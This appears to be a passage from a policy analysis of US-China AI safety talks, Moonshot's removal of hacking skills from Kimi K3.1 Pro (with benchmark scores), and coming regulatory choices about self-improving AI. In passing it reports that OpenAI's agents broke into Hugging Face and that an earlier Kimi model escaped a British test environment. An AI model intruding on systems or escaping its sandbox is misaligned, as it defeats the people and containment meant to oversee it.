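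Agreeing to talk required little of either side, since SCSP points out that neither agreed to slow anything down. Roytburg says the United States first proposed the incident channel, so it is also weak evidence of what Beijing wanted most.

Whom China sends to the dialogue, and what they bring, could still indicate its priorities. The first official talks on AI between the two governments, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. According to Geopolitechs, the Chinese side concentrated on American restrictions, and some Americans complained that it had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials. If China now sends people who test models, it will have to devote resources to preparing methods and results for them to discuss.

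Even Chinese participants who are serious about frontier risk would have reasons to hold back. Geopolitechs reports fears in China that joint tests could be used to collect intelligence on Chinese developers. It also reports that access to a model's internals would probably cross a red line. Exchanging test methods avoids most of this problem. A Chinese report of a serious incident in a Chinese model would be a better sign of commitment, because it would embarrass a national company and help a rival.

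### Moonshot's cut to hacking skills

Only one of the three events involved anyone giving up a capability, and it was a company that did so. On 23 October 2026 the Beijing developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material related to cyberattacks from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

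| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cut doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, because the cut removed only about a sixth of the 57.2 percentage points that the new version would otherwise have gained.

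Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid extending what freely available models can do, which is narrower than making the model harmless. The scores match that aim. The uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's model, while the released one falls slightly below it. An attacker who can already use DeepSeek's model therefore gains little from Moonshot's release, at least on this test.

Losing these skills seems to have done little commercial harm. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Some defenders may miss the skills, though. Roytburg reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer, the platform's staff turned to an open Chinese model because the safeguards of closed American models blocked their defensive work.

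No available account ties Moonshot's decision to official Chinese guidance. Constantin gives the company's own reason and mentions pressure from Washington, which had accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. In August, the previous model had escaped from a British test environment. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts the decision in the context of growing fears about AI-powered attacks. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) considers it unusual for a product launch to describe reduced hacking ability so frankly, which suggests that Moonshot wanted customers and governments to notice it.

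Official influence is possible. Less than six weeks earlier, version 3.0 had given AI-driven cyberattacks a separate heading. Moonshot also removed dangerous training data, as TC260 has recommended since 2024, although versions 1.0 and 2.0 applied this to weapons, not hacking. But a general instruction to developers would presumably have covered DeepSeek too, and its model scored higher than Moonshot's, though DeepSeek may have released that model before any such instruction.

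If a regulator did ask Moonshot to limit its model's abilities, it would be the first known case of Chinese officials doing this because of a frontier risk. If the company acted alone, the decision is evidence about Moonshot, not about the state's priorities.

Regulators will soon face a harder choice over AI that improves itself, which both *Qiushi* and version 3.0 warn about. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". If regulators made Zhipu wait until people could review what the model was changing, they would slow a leading Chinese company in a race that the government wants it to win.
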